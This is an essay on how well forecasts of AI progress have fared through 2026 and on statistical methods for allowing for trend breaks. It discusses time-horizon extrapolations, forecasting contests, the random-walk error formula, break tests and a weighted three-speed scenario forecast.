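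This uncertainty about the required horizon was one reason the group looked for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1:

months to automated coder = d × log₂((u₁ − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Here u₀ is today's uplift, u₁ is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d is the doubling time of the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u₀ = 2, u₁ = 20 and d = 5 months, which put the automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.04 times as fast today, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be 44 months, about twice as long.

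Extrapolations of the time horizon and of company revenue gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs for both extrapolations.

The largest revision came three months later, on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Once this milestone is reached, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, had put his median for the milestone at about the end of 2028.

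METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. The group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, and half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Because these futures had been so unlikely in the August forecast, that date depends on the least supported part of the model. The date became later when the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May.

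The forecast dates for these milestones have not yet arrived, so the revisions show more about the forecasters' uncertainty than about their accuracy. In 2025, for example, Lifland put his median for a similar coding milestone at 2030, later than the group's model's date of December 2028, because he expected the model to have unknown flaws. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen the later date, but by November he expected a harder milestone to be reached in 2027. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the original *AI 2027* timeline, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

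### Forecasting contests

Contests provide cleaner evidence because many people answer the same question and someone else decides the result. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025, and 421 people replied. The table shows results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
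|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, given how fast AI progressed that year, though some were too high and others too low. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it appears, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score to 24%. Cotra, who answered a week before that announcement, overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but still finished third.

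Epoch AI suggests that forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench partly because they reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending its existing trend. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because they ignored a limit of the test. All the models Epoch AI has run on it have together solved only 87% of the problems, and the median forecast was for a single model to exceed that.

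Forecasters did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. About half of this error (on a logarithmic scale) came from the starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth, because the forecast implied a 3.4-fold increase and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

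A second contest allows a rough comparison between people's forecasts and plain trend lines. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Todd, who joined in August 2025, reports that most participants expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026.

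| Method | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's 25 minutes, doubling every 7 months | 2.2 hours |
| Most LEAP participants | 3 hours |
| GPT-5's 25 minutes, doubling every 135 days | 5.7 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |

AI reached three hours in April 2026, eight months early. The panel's forecast was slightly more accurate than extending the long-run trend, but clearly less accurate than extending the latest year's trend. Todd admits to making the same mistake in other forecasts by choosing values about halfway between the old trend and the new one. METR's revision of its tasks may also have affected the result.

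LEAP participants made larger errors on mathematics and programming tests. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of them, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd partly blames thinking in percentage points. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so scores that have barely moved can be close to rising steeply.

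The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022. As of mid-2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

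### Forecasts of an ability that AI didn't have yet

The worst errors concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, and a foundation offers a million dollars for each. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

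If the experts thought the solution equally likely to come in any year, a 60% chance by 2040 implies only about a 4% chance in the first of the 15 years, though an early success doesn't by itself refute their forecast. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Cotra had been about 80% sure that no AI would write a paper publishable in a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026.

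Forecasters could have extended the trend in FrontierMath scores, which were rising quickly. Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Nobody knew what FrontierMath score would correspond to solving an open problem, so even a perfect forecast of the score would have left it uncertain when AI would solve one.

A trend can also fail soon after someone fits it. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. The test was nearly saturated, but even the bottom of the full range, 8 minutes,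 was above the 2028 forecast. This is the clearest case here of a fitted trend missing a jump in capability level.

### What caused the errors

The table converts some of these errors into time. "Too slow" means that AI reached the level before the forecast date.

| Forecast | How far ahead | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 24-hour horizon | 12 months | About 4 months too slow | Old slope |
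| LEAP's 3-hour horizon at 80% | 16 months | 8 months too slow | Old slope |
| Greenblatt's 8-hour horizon | About 8 months | About 6 months too fast | Expected jump didn't come |
| *AI 2027*'s graph, 4 hours at 80% | 8 months | At least 3 months too fast | Faulty graph |
| *AI 2027*'s model, 120 hours at 80% | 20 months | Over a year too fast | Expected acceleration didn't come |
| 7 minutes without written reasoning | About 20 months | At least 15 months too slow | Missed jump |
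| Famous open mathematics problem | About 30 years | About 28 years too slow | No trend for the ability |

The errors generally grow with the length of the forecast, as we would expect if the main problem is an incorrect slope. Forecasts of up to a year missed by several months, and forecasts of 16 to 20 months missed by eight months to over a year. Most of the breaks that people predicted did not happen by the expected date. The gains in mathematics and in reasoning without writing out steps surprised almost everyone.

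Seven forecasts are far too few to show how common each kind of error is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that too few forecasts have resolved to judge how well calibrated the field's methods are. The long-range forecasts that matter most are the least tested. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

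Forecasters often grade their own predictions, but outsiders' scorecards have their own limits. One such scorecard, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong, and four too early or too uncertain to judge.

The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time for coding uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. Greenblatt helped with the modeling for Cotra's November article on AI research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it. Most of them rely on METR's time horizons, so one unusual model or a change in the tasks can shift those forecasts in the same direction.

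Nearly all the results also come from a period when progress was faster than its long-run average. Forecasters who extended the most recent trend did well then, but they would have done badly if growth had returned to its old rate in 2026, as several careful people expected.

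## How should a forecaster allow for breaks?

A forecaster needs wider error bars than those on a fitted line, which leave out the risk that the trend will change. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how fast errors should grow as a forecast reaches further ahead, and checked the result against the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. Their formula is a good starting point for AI, but it leaves out the kind of break that matters most.

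### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n

For AI, y could be the logarithm of the time horizon. The drift μ is the average change per step, and n is a random shock with variance K². A forecaster who uses a regression line assumes that deviations from it are temporary, and so forecasts a return to the line. In a random walk, each shock has a lasting effect on y, so the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds the estimated drift for each step ahead.

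A forecast τ steps ahead misses τ shocks, whose variances add up to K²τ. It also relies on a drift estimated from the last m changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and any error in it repeats at every step, which contributes K²τ²/m. The total is:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

In the table, K is one doubling a year and the forecaster has estimated the drift from five yearly changes.

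| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from the drift estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2-fold |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9-fold |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 45-fold |

Dividing the same years into shorter steps doesn't help to estimate the drift. Halving the step length halves K² and doubles both τ and m, so the formula gives the same answer. Two dozen AI models released over two years therefore provide little more information about the drift than the first and last alone. The models in between mainly help to estimate K.

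Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. Starting from each year in turn, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. A version of the formula that allows for this, with a correlation of about 0.45 between successive changes, matched the errors well.

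The test somewhat favored trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop, and technologies that improved for years before reversing were more likely to be dropped. Most of the remaining technologies also improved far more slowly than AI does, and the faster-improving ones were less predictable, with K roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If AI followed that pattern, a time horizon that doubles three times a year would have a K of more than two doublings, though this extrapolates well beyond the data.

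The formula covers level jumps, which are just large shocks, but not a change in the drift itself. If the drift changes by δ just after the forecast, this adds δτ to the error and δ²τ² to the expected squared error. For example, if the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven, a two-year forecast will be about six times too high. Collecting more old data shrinks the τ²/m term but not the δ²τ² term.

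Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of the technologies they studied had such breaks. They reply that their measured errors include the effects of these breaks, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is reassuring about technologies on average, but much less so for someone forecasting one technology whose trend changed two years ago.

### Testing for a break

Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because recessions and new policies often change how an economy behaves. The simplest test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, applies when the forecaster already knows the date of the possible break. It compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after that date:

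F = ((S − S₁ − S₂)/2) / ((S₁ + S₂)/(N − 4))

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines, and N is the number of data points. If there are 24 models, S = 10, and S₁ + S₂ = 7, then F is about 4.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.5 only 5% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence of a break.

That 5% false alarm rate holds only if the forecaster picked the date without looking at the scores. September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, might qualify. Picking a date because the chart bends there is effectively testing many dates and keeping the best one. Someone who tested ten unrelated dates would get at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

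Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding breaks at unknown dates. It tries the allowed ways of cutting the series into segments, fits each segment separately and keeps the cuts that leave the smallest total error. A penalty for extra breaks keeps it from adding too many. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, used a version that needs at least ten observations between breaks. If the same minimum applies at the ends of the series, the method can find at most two breaks in a series of 30 AI models, and none among the latest ten, where a forecaster would most like to find one.

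The method also tends to date late breaks too early. In simulated series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, it placed the break at the 62nd on average. Most AI series have far fewer than 100 observations.

In simulations with moderate noise, the method that Ho and colleagues applied to AI scores detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. On the real scores, it placed a break in April 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm. The bigger problem is its 38% false-alarm rate. Even if the method caught every real doubling, a forecaster who thought there was a 10% chance that the pace had just doubled should raise that to only about 23% after an alarm.

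### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann show that even a forecaster who is sure of a break can do better by keeping some data from before it. Older data pull the estimate toward the old rate, but they also reduce the effect of chance. The benefit is more likely to outweigh the harm when the break is small or recent.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, work out the trade-off for a random walk whose drift breaks, the case that Farmer and Lafond leave out. If the forecaster averages the last w changes, and only b of them came after the break, the expected squared error in the drift is:

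δ² × ((w − b)/w)² + K²/w

The table applies this to 30 past changes, six of them since the break. Errors are in units of K².

| Size of the break (δ/K) | Last 6 changes | Last 9 changes | All 30 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

When the break is a quarter the size of the noise, it is best to ignore it and use all the data. When the break is as large as the noise, including old data makes the forecast much worse. In the middle case, it helps to keep a few old changes, but that advantage fades as new data arrive. With 20 changes since the same break, the best window would include only about two from before it.

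In practice nobody knows the size of the break, and estimating it adds error. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, which used 100 to 200 observations, calculating the ideal window generally did slightly worse than dropping the data from before the break. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* warns that there are usually so few data after a break that theory developed for large samples may be misleading.

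Pesaran and Pick recommend making the same forecast from several windows of past data and averaging the results, which doesn't require knowing the date or size of a break. In their calculations for 100 observations, averaging barely increased the squared error when there was no break, and reduced it by about a third of the noise variance when the break was as large as the noise. On weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest average error of the methods they compared, though many of the differences could be due to chance.

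A forecaster can make a rough allowance for breaks in AI progress by averaging forecasts based on METR's January 2026 doubling times, which are 197 days for models from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, these give about 58, 110 and 275 hours a year later. Averaging the number of doublings gives 120 hours. I would trust that figure more than any of the three because past forecasts depended so much on the choice of starting year.

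### Correcting a forecast that has already missed

When the newest result lands far from the trend line, economic forecasters often add the latest error to every future forecast, a method Clements and Hendry (1996) study in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. If the line predicted 16 hours for today and a new model reaches 32, the forecaster doubles all later forecasts.

This correction works well when the level jumps and stays there. If the surprise was only noise, the correction adds that noise to forecasts that were fine. When the errors are independent, it doubles the variance of the forecast error. Averaging the last few errors adds less noise but makes the forecaster slower to react. A random walk forecast already includes the full correction, because it starts from the latest value.

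Clements and Hendry show that the correction removes the bias only when the trend's slope has stayed the same. In the example where the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven, a corrected forecast would be 1.3 doublings too high again within a year.

For AI, then, these methods are most useful for adjusting to a break that happened a year or more ago. With data on a few dozen models, they are little help with a break in the past few months. They offer no protection against a break that comes after the forecast, so the forecaster has to allow for that by assigning probabilities to different futures.

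### A forecast with three speeds

This example starts from a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR could measure reliably in May 2026. It assumes, for illustration, a 70% chance that the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a 20% chance that growth slows to one doubling a year, and a 10% chance that the doubling time shortens to 2.5 months. The last column shows when each path reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

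| Doubling time | Weight | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 70% | 45 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours | 28 months |
| 12 months | 20% | 23 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours | 84 months |
| 2.5 months | 10% | 84 hours | 446 hours | 12,400 hours | 17 months |

After six months the fastest path is less than four times as high as the slowest. After one year it is 14 times as high, and after two years 194 times.

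Breaks also affect dates unevenly. Compared with the middle path, the speed-up brings the 2,000-hour horizon forward by less than a year, while the slowdown delays it by more than four and a half years. If a forecaster gives only a range of dates, that range will extend much further late than early, even if an early arrival is the greater worry.

A forecaster can add the mixture to Farmer and Lafond's formula. Measured in doublings, the three speeds contribute a variance of about 1.1τ², with τ in years. In the example with K = 1 and five years of data, this variance from possible breaks is slightly less than the formula's own variance at one year, 1.5 times as large at two years and nearly three times as large at five.

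The next table shows how the two-year forecast responds to different weights.

| Weights (4, 12 and 2.5 months) | Median | Average | Chance of more than 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 1,024 hours | 1,970 hours | 80% |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 1,024 hours | 1,780 hours | 60% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1,024 hours | 3,110 hours | 80% |
| 35%, 55%, 10% | 64 hours | 1,640 hours | 45% |

The average depends mostly on the least likely path. In the first row, the 10% chance of a speed-up contributes almost two-thirds of the average. The median doesn't change with the weights until the slow path passes 50%, and then it falls sixteenfold. Neither number is a good summary alone, so a forecaster would do better to publish all three paths with their weights.

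A forecaster could base the weights on how often breaks have happened. Epoch AI's ECI data contain one break in four years. If breaks keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 39%, not far from the 30% in the example. But that rate is estimated from a single break, so the 39% is mostly judgment.

The example also starts every break immediately, which exaggerates the effect. If growth slowed only after six months, the horizon would reach 64 hours after a year instead of 32. A more careful version would start the breaks at different dates and include a path that returns to the old seven-month doubling time. That path reaches about 52 hours after one year and 172 after two.

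### Trends, inputs and stories

A forecaster can also predict the inputs to AI and work out the scores from them, as Whitfill and colleagues did with compute. The record of other technologies suggests that this often makes little difference, though it sounds more rigorous than extending the trend in scores. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend the trend in costs over time with forecasts that use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. When one forecast was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

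We should expect this when production grows exponentially, because both methods then give nearly the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. An input model therefore adds little independent evidence when the input grows steadily. It is most useful when there is a specific reason to expect that growth to change, such as OpenAI's projection that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Even then, the forecaster has to predict the input, and Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does.

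Forecasters face a harder choice when there is a good argument that a trend must end. Farmer and Lafond point out that each technology's good and bad years had particular causes, yet the long-run trends were consistent enough to forecast without knowing them. Knowing the details can even mislead forecasters, as with American nuclear power, whose cost they underestimated by about a factor of three for several decades. In AI, funding and enthusiasm collapsed in the late 1980s, but the strength of chess programs kept rising smoothly.

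One explanation is that people can name only some of a trend's causes. When a known cause weakens, money and competition push developers toward others that few outsiders had thought of. A trend can also last because an industry plans around it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying that his prediction about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any chipmaker that progressed more slowly than he predicted would fall behind its competitors.

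The examples behind this case for trends can mislead, because long trends are easy to remember. Anyone who extended Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong for the next decade. People also sometimes read too much into the argument. Long experience with technology is a reason to expect exponential growth to continue, but not much reason to expect it to continue at the latest speed. AI's long-lived trend is the seven-month doubling time, and the four-month one is only about two years old.

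I think a forecaster should change the weights in response to a story when it includes a quantity that others can measure, a date by which that quantity will matter, and an explanation of why developers couldn't switch to something else. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a chip shortage arrives on time, a 70% chance that better algorithms fail to make up for it, and a 70% chance that the effect is large enough to slow the trend to one doubling a year. If those judgments are independent, the story has a 34% chance of being right. That would justify raising the probability of the slow path from 20% to perhaps a third, but not replacing the trend with the story.

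### When to change the forecast

New measurements can shift the weights, but slowly. METR's wide interval for the early Claude Mythos Preview corresponds to a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. Suppose that six months into the forecast, the best model measures 23 hours, as the slow path predicts. By Bayes' rule, the slow path's probability rises from 20% to 44%, and the four-month path is still more likely, at 55%. If the best model measures 32 hours after a year, that result alone raises the slow path's probability from its original 20% to 94%. Ordinary shocks and doubt about the starting value would make both changes smaller.

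Two surprises in a row are also weaker evidence of a break than they look. A result should land above an 80% forecast interval 10% of the time. Two in a row would happen 1% of the time if surprises were independent, but the correlation that Farmer and Lafond found raises this to about 3%.

Different kinds of news call for different changes:

| News | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The testers replace their tasks | Rerun older models on the new tasks and refit; leave the weights alone |
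| One record model lands far from the forecast | Move part of the way toward the new level; keep the speed |
| Models from several developers miss in the same direction for six months or more | Shift weight toward a faster or slower path |
| Chip deliveries, data center construction or lending slows | Raise the slow path for later years, before scores change |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Raise the fast path a little, and more if scores also steepen |

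In a 2026 report for the policy research organization RAND, Sarma and colleagues say that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several imperfect indicators in near real time, including time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Language models drafted most of the report's text. The human researchers directed the work, checked it and corrected errors, including citations to nonexistent papers. How the report was written matters less for its planning advice, which readers can judge by the reasoning, than it would for new data.

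Their main advice is to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In the three-speed example, this means looking first for measures that would help on all three paths, such as the ability to test new models quickly, and also making some plans for the 10% path, even though the median forecast leaves it out.

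They also recommend choosing, in advance, developments that would trigger a reassessment. One of their examples is an AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is one working week. At the current pace of one doubling every four months, horizons would reach two weeks in four months and four weeks in eight, at 50% reliability. Another example is AI automating more than half of AI research, which outsiders would find much harder to verify.

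The same report warns against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. The warning is consistent with the advice on triggers if a trigger starts a review and leaves the response open. Forecasters can be stricter with themselves, because a needless refit takes an afternoon. They can write down beforehand which results will make them change their weights, and then change them if those results occur.
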